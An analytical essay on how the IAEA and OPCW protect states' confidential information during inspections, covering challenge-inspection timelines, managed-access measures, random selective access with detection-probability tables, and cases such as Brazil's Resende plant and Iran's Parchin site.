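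Reports on GovAtom usually carry the marking "restricted distribution", which offers limited protection. A blog called *Arms Control Law* posted the agency's 2014 paper on safeguards, which was marked both "restricted distribution" and "for official use only". The paper discussed general methods and revealed no state's secrets, but the reports on Iran also carry the "restricted distribution" marking.

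A report may also go to the UN Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the agency regularly updated both the Council and the Board on what its inspectors had verified. The Council has its own practice for publishing documents, and Iran complained that the Council released reports before the Board had decided to make them public.

Some documents that would help outsiders understand an inspection remain secret. In September 2025 the Director-General and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement on resuming inspections after the June attacks. The Director-General told the Board that the agreement was "not a public one" because it dealt with how to implement safeguards, and described it only in general terms (IAEA (2025)). The public therefore could not read the terms on which inspectors would return to Iran, although it could read the names of the three suspect locations.

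### What the Board needs to know

Paragraph 5 of the model agreement allows the agency to give the Board "specific information" about a state, but only as far as the agency needs to do its job under the agreement. The Board needs detail to judge whether a state is complying, but sharing that detail reveals the state's confidential information.

Iran reads the phrase as a limit on how much detail the agency may report. It holds that the Board needs to know what the agency has concluded, and that neither the agency's written reports nor its technical briefings should describe individual facilities at length. Iran would let the agency publish only a list of facilities and the amounts and types of nuclear material in "effective kilograms", a limit it bases on the detailed arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement.

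The effective kilogram is a unit that gives more weight to material closer to weapon grade. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the model agreement defines it as the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. A stock of 100 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapon grade, comes to 100 × 0.6², or 36 effective kilograms. A stock of 14,400 kilograms of ordinary reactor fuel, enriched to 5 per cent, also comes to 36. A reader would therefore learn very little from a figure of 36 unless the report also gave the enrichment.

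The opposite reading starts from the Board's duty under the model agreement to decide, from what the Director-General reports, whether the agency can still verify that a state has not diverted nuclear material. If the agency cannot, the Board may refer the matter to the Security Council. Governments can hardly make such a decision responsibly with only the Secretariat's conclusion and none of the evidence. In November 2025 the Board adopted a resolution recognising that it needed "objective, technical information" about Iran (IAEA (2025)). By then Iran had gone five months without giving the agency the information it had requested on the state of its enriched uranium.

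The resolution shows what the Board wants, but it doesn't settle what the agreement allows, since the Board is a party to the argument. An article of the Additional Protocol offers a partial precedent. It lets a state restrict inspectors' access as long as they can still carry out the activities "necessary" for their work. Rosenthal and colleagues record that Greece wanted the text to specify that the agency would decide what was necessary, and that the chairman replied that the negotiators already understood it that way. If the same holds for paragraph 5, the agency decides how much the Board should see. But the negotiators were discussing access to sites, so the comparison is only suggestive.

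The wording of paragraph 5 supports the agency on what it may give the Board. It allows the Board to receive "specific" information and uses "summarized" only for what is published, so the Board is evidently meant to see more than the public. Iran has a better case on publication. If the agency needs a state's consent to publish even a summary of its nuclear material, it is hard to find support in that paragraph for publishing a detailed report over the state's objection.

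In practice the two questions are difficult to separate. Iran was already complaining in 2005 that Western media obtained reports before the Board met to discuss them. The Director-General now has to assume that any detail in a report will become public. The agency could put national totals for each enrichment level in the written report and discuss exact storage locations only in closed briefings. That might work for declared uranium, although Iran objects to detailed briefings as well. It would not work for an undeclared site, because the location is part of the finding and governments cannot assess the state's explanation without it.

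### How the IAEA and OPCW rules differ

The confidentiality provisions in the IAEA's Statute, safeguards agreements and protocol are mainly addressed to the agency and its staff, whereas the OPCW's rules also explicitly bind its members. Iran argues that the Board and the member states must respect the IAEA's provisions too, and has asked the Director-General to remind governments of this. The narrow wording may be why Rosenthal and colleagues could write in 2010 that they knew of no case in which the IAEA had violated its duty, even though Iran had begun complaining about leaks years earlier. A diplomat who passes a Board report to a journalist exposes the inspected state's secrets even if the agency has broken no rule.

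| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Published tiers | The agency uses several levels, but its public accounts do not define them | Three tiers, with published definitions and examples |
| Notice of staff access | States must consent to the inspectors assigned to them; public accounts mention no duty to give notice about other staff | At least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared for a state's confidential information |
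| Who receives data | The Board receives specific information as far as necessary; member states can read its papers on GovAtom | Every member state receives declarations and general reports on verification results |
| Consent to release | Required to declassify a document that the agency classified at a state's request, and to publish summarised data on nuclear material; Iran says it also applies to country reports | Written consent of the state that supplied the information or to which it refers |
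| Dispute body | No specialised body; the Board reviews the rules | A Confidentiality Commission |

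## Managed access at chemical sites

The IAEA and the OPCW cannot leak information that their inspectors never saw. The CWC relies on this most in challenge inspections, in which one member state requests a short-notice inspection of any site in another. The site may be an undeclared chemical plant or have nothing to do with chemistry. In *Inspections on Request*, Cooper (1990), then a technical adviser to the British delegation negotiating the convention, mentioned nuclear missile assembly plants, communications facilities and military command complexes.

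Some other arms-control agreements of the time let a government refuse an inspection. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, a state could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that the area held no forbidden equipment, according to *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991). Parts of the US administration wanted a limited right of refusal in the CWC too, and some non-aligned governments were reluctant to accept compulsory inspections at all. The final convention gives the inspected state no right of refusal but lets it manage the inspectors' access.

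### From the request to the report

Part X of the CWC's Verification Annex sets a deadline for nearly every step of a challenge inspection. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site publishes the text as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*.

Suppose a government suspects that a neighbour is storing chemical weapons at an undeclared army depot. It sends a request, with its reasons, to the Director-General and the Executive Council. The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection as frivolous, abusive or outside the convention. Stopping it requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members, or 31 of 41, and neither government may take part in the decision. The Director-General then chooses a team with no nationals of either country. At least 12 hours before the inspectors land, the neighbour learns which site they want to see.

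When the team arrives in the country, the two sides first negotiate the perimeter, the line that the requesting government has drawn around the depot. The inspected state has 24 hours to accept it or propose another, which must enclose the whole of the original. It must bring the inspectors to the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's line becomes final. The state must let the inspectors inside the original perimeter within 108 hours (36 plus 72) of their arrival in the country.

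An uncooperative government can therefore keep the inspectors outside for four and a half days (108 hours). The annex requires access "as soon as possible", but the US Department of Defense regards the full 108 hours as an absolute right, a reading that others dispute. Tucker (2002) reports this dispute in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the proceedings of a workshop of 28 experts from eight countries. A state may also want a wider perimeter to keep the inspectors' monitoring equipment further from sensitive buildings, but a wider perimeter gives a violator more places to put what it has moved.

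Meanwhile, the inspected state must start recording departing vehicles within 12 hours of the team's arrival, though Tucker reports that the OPCW thought this self-monitoring had no credibility. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they take over the monitoring. They can photograph traffic, inspect departing vehicles on a managed-access basis, and sample air and soil in a 50-metre band outside the perimeter. They may not search people or private cars. During one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at once when the shift changed. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and on trucks carrying drums, so an employee could have driven away with incriminating papers.

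Access to declared sites is quicker, because the perimeter is normally the one the state has already declared. Inspectors must reach that perimeter within 24 hours, and at most declared sites they are let in after a briefing of no more than three hours.

At every site, the inspected state briefs the team before it enters, provides a scale map, and can point out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors draw up a plan and negotiate access to particular places. They then have 84 consecutive hours, unless the inspected state agrees to an extension. The Secretariat estimated for the workshop that this is enough time to analyse perhaps five to seven samples on site.

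The team submits a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to its base, and the Director-General sends it to both governments and the Council. The final report is due within 30 days of the inspection. The inspected state receives a draft within 20 days and can identify confidential information unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside the Secretariat. The Secretariat should agree where possible, but it makes the decision. Detailed evidence about the suspected violation goes into an appendix that stays in The Hague. The report itself must assess how much access the inspectors received and whether it was enough to do their job.

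### What the inspected state may hide

Under Part C of the Confidentiality Annex, states may protect confidential information in any way "they deem necessary", as long as they still demonstrate compliance (OPCW). Paragraph 48 of Part X gives examples of such measures for challenge inspections.

| Measure | What it hides | What the inspectors can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive papers from offices | Documents that inspectors might read in passing | The room and its equipment, and any records that the two sides agree to produce |
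| Shrouding displays, stores and equipment, including computers | Markings, construction and exact shape | Where the object is, roughly how big it is, and what connects to it |
| Logging off computers and switching off data displays | Files and live readings, such as temperatures and flow rates | The machines |
| Limiting sample analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals | Everything else in the sample | Whether a listed chemical or its breakdown product is present |
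| Random selective access | Every room or building that the inspectors do not choose | The chosen rooms, possibly with shrouds in them |
| Admitting only individual inspectors, in exceptional cases | The area, from the rest of the team | Whatever one person notices and understands |

How much each measure hinders an inspection depends on what the inspectors are looking for. In the British trials, the hosts shrouded only objects they considered too small to contain anything relevant to the convention. Covering a control panel therefore did little harm to the inspection, whereas covering something the size of a reaction vessel would have hidden what the inspectors had come to find. Switching off displays hinders inspectors more in a chemical plant than in an ammunition store, because the readings help to show what the plant is making.

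A guilty government that is allowed to remove papers would remove the incriminating ones. The inspectors' best answer is to ask for records that ought to exist. Tucker lists production logs, overtime sheets and orders for raw materials, which inspectors can compare with each other and with the site's stated purpose. A gap in the records might be significant. Computer files were harder to use, even when the computers were left on, because in 2002 the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing.

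When only one inspector enters, the others cannot confirm what that person saw. Tucker gives the example of a commercial pilot plant, where a company tests a new process before building it at full size. The team might stand at the door while one member walks through. If that member is a munitions expert, he or she may miss an unusual piece of chemical equipment.

A state that gives less than full access must also make "every reasonable effort" to resolve the suspicion by other means and to show that anything it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a shroud or let the inspectors look into a room from the doorway.

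The weakness of managed access lies in the word "reasonable". In 1991 Greco pointed out that the negotiators had not settled who would decide if the inspectors and the inspected state could not agree. The final text resolves disputes over the perimeter in the inspected state's favour, but leaves access inside it to negotiation. Tucker's workshop report says managed-access measures are available only if the inspection team agrees to them, while paragraph 48 calls them a right of the inspected state. Whichever is correct, inspectors cannot forcibly remove a shroud. They can only record that it stayed on and leave the Executive Council to judge what that means.

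A violator may find that outcome acceptable. The workshop participants expected such a government to keep inspectors out of any building that held filled chemical munitions, because refusing access would do it less political harm than having the munitions discovered.

### Random selection

Britain began testing these measures before the convention existed. Over two years, it held six practice challenge inspections at government-owned sites to find out whether it could demonstrate compliance while protecting its military secrets. A defence minister described the completed programme to Parliament in November 1990 (Hansard, 1990).

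In the early trials, the hosts granted access a little at a time. Cooper reports that the inspectors became frustrated at having to argue for access to every building, especially when one they had finally entered was empty. They grew more suspicious and demanded more access. The British responded with random selective access, in which the inspected state sets the proportion of rooms or buildings it will open and the inspectors choose which ones.

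At an air force station that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors could enter 20 per cent of the visible bunkers, and some of those they picked contained nuclear weapons. The inspectors waited outside while the hosts covered sensitive features, and the hosts' staff submitted to checks that they were carrying nothing away. At another site, which designed and produced nuclear weapon components, the hosts divided one building into about forty zones and again offered access to up to 20 per cent. They divided very sensitive zones further and offered access to a percentage of the sub-zones. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, but according to Cooper the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it held.

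Cooper also thought that the free choice effectively showed that none of the bunkers held chemical weapons, because the hosts could not have predicted it. That is too strong. Suppose a site has 200 similar rooms, of which 10 hide evidence, and the inspectors open 20 at random. There are C(200,20) ways of choosing 20 rooms from 200, and C(190,20) of them miss all 10 incriminating rooms. The chance of finding at least one is

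1 − C(190,20)/C(200,20) ≈ 66 per cent.

A rougher calculation gives nearly the same answer. Each incriminating room has a 90 per cent chance of staying shut, so the chance that all ten stay shut is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent. That leaves a 65 per cent chance of finding something. The result depends heavily on the number of rooms opened, and even more on the number that hide evidence.

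| Rooms opened out of 200 | Chance of finding evidence if 10 rooms hide it | Chance if only 1 room hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 5% |
| 20 | 66% | 10% |
| 40 | 90% | 20% |
| 60 | 97% | 30% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 50% |

Opening 40 rooms corresponds to the British 20 per cent. At that rate, random selection would probably expose a stockpile spread over ten bunkers but miss a single laboratory. If the hosts open 20 per cent of the zones, and then 20 per cent of the sub-zones within each of those, the inspectors' chance of reaching any particular sub-zone falls to 4 per cent.

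These figures also assume that the inspectors recognise evidence when they see it, which is less likely if the hosts have shrouded half the room, and that nobody moves the evidence after the inspectors choose a bunker. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the effect on a guilty government if the inspectors choose the bunker that holds the evidence. The government must then let them in or withdraw its offer, and withdrawing the offer at that point looks much worse than never having made it.

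In a fictional scenario discussed at the 2002 workshop, inspectors accepted access to 5 randomly chosen rooms out of 15 in a government research laboratory. Some participants thought this was probably a mistake, because random selection works best on buildings that look alike and serve the same purpose, such as a row of bunkers. If the laboratory had been making nerve agent in only one room, the inspectors would have had a one in three chance of opening that room. Several participants wanted the team to walk through the building first with all the doors open and then choose five rooms to examine closely. That would have improved the odds if anything suspicious was visible from the corridor, but the inspectors would have glimpsed all 15 rooms.

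Random selection also protects secrets less well than Cooper suggested. Cooper argued that opening a fifth of the bunkers kept the inspectors from learning the store's total capacity and contents. But if the bunkers are similar, anyone who can count the weapons in a random fifth of them can multiply by five to estimate the total. The shrouds therefore have to prevent counting as well as hide the weapons' design.

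### What inspectors may take away

After the inspection, the team's clothes and instruments may carry traces of the site's chemicals. The OPCW's confidentiality policy sets out increasingly drastic measures for dealing with them. Inspectors can change clothes before or after a task, leave personal belongings outside an area, and give their equipment an extra cleaning. If that is not enough, the equipment can go under joint seal to the Secretariat, where staff decontaminate it while a representative of the inspected state watches. Otherwise, inspectors can leave a detachable part, such as a filter, at the site. As a last resort, they leave the whole instrument.

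That could become expensive, and a hostile government might use the procedures to confiscate equipment such as a mass spectrometer without good reason. The policy therefore forbids states to abuse the procedures or use them to delay verification.

To apply the rule that the inspected state must consent or hold a copy, inspectors give the state a list of the documents and photographs they have gathered, along with copies. Anything missing from the list counts as irrelevant to the inspection. The inspectors must return it or destroy it under the state's supervision, and may not discuss it even with the rest of their team. In 2002, according to Tucker, the team would ask the site's staff to take each photograph twice with an instant film camera, so that each side left with a print. The OPCW had excluded digital cameras because their images were too easy to manipulate.

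Keeping documents locked up on site suits plants that the OPCW visits repeatedly. The standing agreement for such a plant must specify what the inspectors will store there, which areas they may enter and which records they may see. Storage on site should meet the Secretariat's own minimum standards "to the extent practicable". Because the inspected party holds the documents between visits, the inspectors need some assurance that nobody has altered them. The fibre-optic and adhesive seals on the workshop's equipment list could provide it. An undeclared army depot has no standing agreement, so the two sides would have to settle all this during the 84 hours.

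### Practice inspections

Other governments soon followed the British example. The Conference on Disarmament (1990), the Geneva forum that negotiated the CWC, listed 17 reports from twelve countries on trial inspections among its documents for that year. Ten of the reports covered challenge inspections, including Soviet and Czechoslovak trials at military sites.

The trials tested quite different things. In February 1989 West Germany rehearsed a routine inspection at a multi-purpose chemical plant to see whether the draft rules gave inspectors workable criteria for confirming that a civilian plant was making nothing forbidden (Conference on Disarmament). East Germany proposed conducting challenge inspections in increasingly intrusive stages, with inspectors moving to the next stage only if the results so far justified it. The United States tried that method twice, according to Greco. In June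 1990 France held a two-day trial at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive" and concluded that it needed more trials, according to the bulletin that published Cooper's article.

After using random selection in four trials at military sites, Britain concluded that inspectors could check even a nuclear weapons store effectively without learning its secrets. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told the 2002 workshop that hosts could offer some form of access to any building, however sensitive, if they had prepared the site carefully.

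Much of the remaining advice from these trials was about how hosts should behave. Cooper wanted officials to decide in advance the minimum they had to hide at each sensitive site and to be open about the rest, since satisfied inspectors leave sooner. Walker added that when hosts seemed too helpful, inspectors felt they were being led and became suspicious. At American military sites, by contrast, hosts tended to make their opening briefings as uninformative as possible.

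One British exercise included an observer, a role the convention allows the requesting state to fill if the inspected state agrees. The observer had instructions to collect intelligence, and the hosts responded by confining the observer to a small room for the whole inspection. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of concealing essential information. The confinement protected the hosts' secrets but lost them the public argument, which might matter more in a real dispute.

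After the convention entered into force, states continued to hold exercises, some with OPCW staff. By 2002 Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States had all done so. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three-quarters of what they heard. All the exercises used teams of about ten people, whereas the workshop's scenario, set in a 700-acre chemical complex, called for 30.

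These exercises are good evidence that a well-prepared host can protect a secret from competent visitors for a few days, but much weaker evidence that the visitors would have detected a violation. Cooper describes no trial in which the hosts hid a mock chemical weapon for the inspectors to find, so the British detection rate is unknown. The hosts also wanted the exercises to work, whereas a government storing nerve agent would use every hour of delay and every permitted shroud while its diplomats defended it in The Hague.

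### Why nobody has asked for a real one

A real challenge inspection would provide better evidence, but no state had requested one by 2002, five years after the convention entered into force, and none is known to have done so since. By 2002 the United States had nevertheless repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantánamo Bay.

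Participants at Tucker's workshop discussed several reasons why governments hold back from requesting inspections. A government may have to reveal intelligence to justify its request, and may face a retaliatory request in return. Many states would also take a request as an insult if it came without private consultations first, but consultations give a violator time to remove evidence. The longer states go without using their right to request an inspection, the more dramatic the first request becomes, and the more embarrassing it would be if the inspectors found nothing.

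*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018 instead of bombing Syrian sites after the attack in Douma. Governments have generally preferred less confrontational methods. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, judges that the OPCW has successfully managed a range of compliance problems, using responses such as informal clarification and technical assistance.

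Managed access also has a place in ordinary inspections. *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual from India's National Authority for the CWC for officials who escort OPCW teams, applies the rules from Part X to some routine visits. If a plant that handles direct precursors of chemical weapons has no standing agreement, and the inspectors ask to see areas beyond the usual ones, the escorts are to negotiate access as they would in a challenge inspection. The American company that covered the labels on its pipes used much the same technique, at a site where the inspectors had no particular reason to suspect anything.

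## Managed access at nuclear sites

IAEA inspectors sometimes ask to see places where they do not normally check nuclear material, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts or an office building next to a reactor. The Additional Protocol calls these visits complementary access. Governments were more willing to accept them because Article 7 lets the inspected state limit what inspectors see.

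The IAEA already had some experience with such limits. Under the 1971 model agreement, a state could ask for a special accounting area around a commercially sensitive step in a plant. Inspectors could then measure the nuclear material entering and leaving that area without watching the process inside. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the Secretariat left managed access out of its first draft of the protocol but added an article on it to the second.

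### What Article 7 allows

A state can request managed access to stop proliferation-sensitive information from spreading, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. Physical protection covers the guards, fences and alarms that keep thieves and saboteurs away from nuclear material. Germany gave the example of site maps that must not leave the premises.

Several governments wanted a longer list of grounds for managed access. Germany proposed adding classified information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then classify whatever it wanted. Australia proposed national security, then decided the phrase was too open to interpretation. Neither ground appears in the final text.

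Whatever the state hides, the agency must be able to do what is necessary to give "credible assurance" that the location contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Germany argued that nobody can prove the absence of something. The Secretariat replied that proving absence should be possible at a specific location, though it did not claim to do so for a whole country.

Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the state decides which facts are commercially sensitive. But the IAEA decides which inspection activities are necessary, which gives its inspectors more formal authority than inspectors have in a challenge inspection under the CWC. In practice, if a state refuses, IAEA inspectors can only report the refusal, as OPCW inspectors do.

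Managed access also has to work quickly. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice of complementary access, but two hours is enough if inspectors are already at the site for another purpose, and in exceptional circumstances it may give even less. In 34 of 35 cases in field trials, inspectors reached the requested place within 15 minutes. A state may tell the agency in advance where it is likely to want managed access, but does not have to. The negotiating record does not set out how the two sides should agree on arrangements within two hours, so an unprepared host could cause a long delay without formally refusing access.

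### The American rules and the national security exclusion

Under *Complementary access* in the US Code of Federal Regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security hosts inspectors at the sites it regulates. The bureau notifies the company in writing and seeks a warrant if the company refuses to admit the inspectors.

A Host Team of government officials must be present throughout the visit. The company may brief the inspectors for up to an hour, and the team's leader consults the company before agreeing which areas the inspectors may look at. The team can remove sensitive papers or cover equipment, as hosts do at chemical sites. Inspectors may not see pricing, personnel or patent records, or most research data, unless the leader decides that access is appropriate and necessary. They also need the team's consent to take away any document, photograph or sample, according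 to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and conduct of complementary access*. If these limits prevent the inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make "every reasonable effort" to find another way.

The team cannot include anyone from the federal agencies that enforce environmental, mine safety and workplace safety rules. A company therefore has less reason to fear that letting IAEA inspectors in will lead to a fine under those rules.

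Under another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Host Team's leader also decides whether a request for access is consistent with the protocol. This seems to give the host a power that the negotiators of Article 7 meant for the agency. More importantly, the American protocol has a national security exclusion, which the model lacks. The United States does not declare locations, information or activities of "direct national security significance", or give inspectors access to them (U.S. Code). The exclusion covers current and former Defense and Energy Department sites that meet this description.

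American law is especially strict about environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect soil, air or water to look for traces of nuclear work. Before any sampling, the President must report to Congress that it is necessary to help the IAEA detect undeclared activities in a country without nuclear weapons, and that it will not expose national security information. Under the U.S. Code, setting a good example for other countries does not count as a reason.

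Only the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states can have such an exclusion. *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2017), a report to the US Congress, says that the IAEA may seek access even to military facilities in other states. The difference makes sense because the treaty allows the United States, for example, to have nuclear weapons, so an inspector who found one at an American base would not have discovered a violation.

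The United States accepted its protocol voluntarily, largely to persuade others. Hirsch (2004) reports in *The IAEA Additional Protocol* that Belgium, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain resisted American efforts to strengthen the draft because it would not apply to the United States. President Clinton broke the deadlock by promising to apply the new measures at home as fully as possible. The American rules are therefore a useful guide to organising a visit, but provide little evidence that managed access would expose a violation, because the host can withdraw its most sensitive sites altogether.

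### Drawings that stay at the plant

At a uranium enrichment plant, inspectors need detailed drawings to notice changes. They check the design during construction, sometimes monthly, and re-examine the design information at least once a year afterwards. A valve where the drawings show a plain pipe may mean that someone is preparing to redirect the uranium gas.

The drawings could also help another country build a plant. Inspectors therefore usually leave sensitive drawings and photographs at the plant, in a secure enclosure sealed by both the agency and the state (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*). The state can check its seal to see whether inspectors have opened the enclosure without the state, and the agency can check its own to see whether the operator has altered a drawing since the last visit, perhaps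 to make a new pipe look original.

Because the drawings stay in the inspected state, they cannot leak from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna, and the state knows exactly who has read them and when. But the agency's specialists cannot compare them at headquarters with satellite images or intelligence about other plants. If the state stops cooperating, the agency loses access to both the drawings and the plant, when it would most want to work out what the plant could do.

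### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

Even when the drawings are good, somebody has to compare them with the machines, and centrifuge plant operators resisted this for years. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry at the Dutch enrichment plant at Almelo.

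Six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 to resolve the problem. They were Australia, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, the United States and West Germany. The IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, used government records to show how badly the three European partners in URENCO disagreed. By late 1981, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make a separate deal with the inspectors for Almelo.

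The participants considered many ways of limiting access. For a planned plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues narrowed 290 combinations of measures to ten candidate strategies in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981). In one option, the inspector would wait outside while plant employees carried sealed radiation detectors through the hall. The agency would then have to confirm remotely where each detector was and whether the employees were using it correctly. Gordon and colleagues doubted that this was practical. They also thought that such substitutes for access could work only for radiation measurements, so inspectors would still have to look at the piping themselves.

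After more than two years, the project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access to the cascade halls, combined with checks on the uranium outside them. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* presents this as the best solution for commercial plants in countries that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors were expected to make between four and twelve unannounced visits a year to a plant with a capacity of up to a million separative work units a year, and the operator had to admit them within two hours of their request. That gave the operator time to put away sensitive tools or documents, but not to dismantle a network of illicit pipes.

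Inside the hall, the inspectors look for undeclared equipment for feeding in or withdrawing uranium, undocumented pipes leaving the area, and changes to the declared piping. They can do this without seeing inside a centrifuge. IAEA guidance for plant designers suggests fixed inspection routes from which inspectors can see the relevant pipes but not proprietary technology. Operators and governments usually do not allow surveillance cameras in the halls, according to Durst and colleagues.

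Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can also hold a radiation detector against a pipe to check that the uranium inside is below 20 per cent enrichment, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards* describes this as a "go/no-go" test because it only needs to show whether the uranium is above or below the threshold. Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental samples, which can reveal past enrichment above the declared level.

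The timing of the visits has to match how long cheating would take. An operator who wanted highly enriched uranium would probably have to change the piping, run the altered cascades, remove the product and, to escape later detection, put everything back. The agency aims to detect within a month the production and diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. Because the operator does not know when the inspectors will come, each day of cheating carries some risk of detection.

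If inspectors make n visits a year at random and independent times, the chance that at least one falls within a period of T days is approximately

1 − e^(−nT/365).

| Duration of the cheating | 4 visits a year | 12 visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% | 9% |
| 10 days | 10% | 28% |
| 30 days | 28% | 63% |
| 90 days | 63% | 95% |

Monthly visits therefore deter a three-month operation well but a ten-day operation poorly. The table also assumes that an inspector who arrives in time will notice the changes.

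Plants have grown much larger since 1983. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, modelled one with a capacity of four million units a year, divided into eight sections. If the operator had a month's production of reactor-grade uranium in stock and had already converted the entire plant, three days of enrichment would yield enough weapon-grade uranium for about 13 bombs. Even a plant with only one such section could make enough for one or two. Changing the piping would also take time, giving inspectors a better chance than the table's three-day figures suggest. But a government rushing to build a bomb might not bother to hide the changes afterwards.

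Continuous measurements can fill some of the gaps between visits. At the Georges Besse II plant in France, scales under the uranium cylinders have sent the inspectorates data every ten minutes under an approach the IAEA introduced in November 2020. The parties limited the frequency to avoid revealing commercial information or details of the centrifuges, according to *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021). The IAEA now spends 60 per cent fewer person-days on inspections there.

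The IAEA has nevertheless kept the unannounced visits to the cascade halls, partly to check that the data are genuine. Goldston and colleagues describe another reason for the visits. An operator could report that a section was closed for maintenance and then alter its piping while the instruments correctly showed that no uranium was flowing.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

Brazil was not one of the six countries in the Hexapartite project, and it developed its own centrifuges. In early 2004, it refused to let IAEA inspectors see the machines at a new enrichment plant at Resende, which it had hidden behind screens. The government said it was protecting valuable national technology. Brazil had not signed the Additional Protocol, so its Article 7 did not apply. Brazil and the IAEA had to find a solution under Brazil's existing safeguards agreement, which also involved Argentina and the two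 countries' joint inspectorate.

Some outside analysts suspected that the screens hid a foreign design that Brazil did not want to acknowledge. Others worried that Iran, whose enrichment programme the IAEA was investigating at the time, could ask for screens too.

IAEA officials visited the plant in October 2004 to examine a revised proposal, and the two sides agreed in principle the following month. Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. It formally opened the plant in 2006.

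The inspectors gave up a direct view of the centrifuges, which would have helped them count the machines and estimate how much uranium the plant could enrich. They could still measure the uranium entering and leaving, and check whether anyone had changed the visible piping. These are the main checks under the Hexapartite approach, so the compromise probably did little to weaken the detection of highly enriched uranium. But it left more doubt about the plant's capacity, which makes it harder to tell whether the operator is secretly processing extra uranium.

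The IAEA now advises designers to consider covers only if restricting access to a location would not adequately protect the secret. Brazil put screens around the equipment that inspectors had come to check, and the agency had to negotiate for months to get a better view of the pipes.

### Iranian samples at Parchin

The dispute over Parchin, a military complex near Tehran, concerned past weapons research rather than commercial technology. The IAEA suspected that Iran had installed a large steel chamber in a building there to test high explosives for a nuclear weapon. Iran denied this. In early 2012 the agency asked to visit the building, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed extensive work at the site, including demolition and soil removal.

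In July 2015, on the day it concluded its nuclear deal with six world powers, Iran also agreed with the IAEA on a plan to settle the remaining questions about its past nuclear work. A separate arrangement covered Parchin, and its text was confidential. In August the Associated Press published what it described as a draft of that text, under which Iranian staff would take the samples and photographs themselves. Iran was not applying the Additional Protocol at the time, so the IAEA again had to negotiate the terms of the visit.

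The IAEA's Director-General, Yukiya Amano, denied that the agency had handed the inspection over to Iran. He argued that the arrangement was technically sound and consistent with normal practice, and that the agency had a legal duty to keep it confidential, as it did with its arrangements in other countries. Publishing the terms without Iran's consent might have made other governments less willing to agree to sensitive inspections.

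Letting the host handle samples has some precedent. The 1965 safeguards rules in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* forbid inspectors to operate a plant, and at declared plants employees often draw samples while inspectors watch. But a plant employee who fills a bottle from a known sampling point has fewer opportunities to cheat than someone wiping surfaces in a suspected weapons laboratory. The result at Parchin would depend on where and how carefully the Iranian staff wiped, and whether they could substitute a clean sample. Gordon and colleagues identified much the same problem in 1981, when they considered letting plant employees carry the detectors.

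Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, said he knew of no previous case in which the agency had let a country under investigation take such samples. Members of the US Congress, which was about to vote on the nuclear deal, complained that they could not read the terms. Without the terms, outsiders could not tell who had chosen the sampling points or how closely the agency would supervise the work, so they had to trust the agency's judgement while that judgement was in dispute.

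In September 2015 Iranian staff took the samples, and Amano visited the building. An Iranian spokesman said that no inspectors had been present during the sampling. Amano told the Board that the agency had monitored the Iranians as they wiped the surfaces and could vouch for the samples' authenticity. Both statements could be true if the agency monitored the sampling by camera.

Amano thus disclosed the main fact critics had objected to, with no obvious harm to Iran's security. This weakens the case for keeping all the terms secret. The exact layout of a military building may well need protection, but a summary of who would take the samples and how the agency would authenticate them would have revealed very little about it. The agency would still have needed Iran's agreement to publish the summary, and Iran had no particular reason to make the inspection more convincing to the US Congress.

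The inspectors had agreed not to take the samples themselves, and it had taken them more than three years to get access to the building. Amano found it empty, with signs of recent renovation. Laboratory analysis found two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, too few to show that anyone had used nuclear material there.

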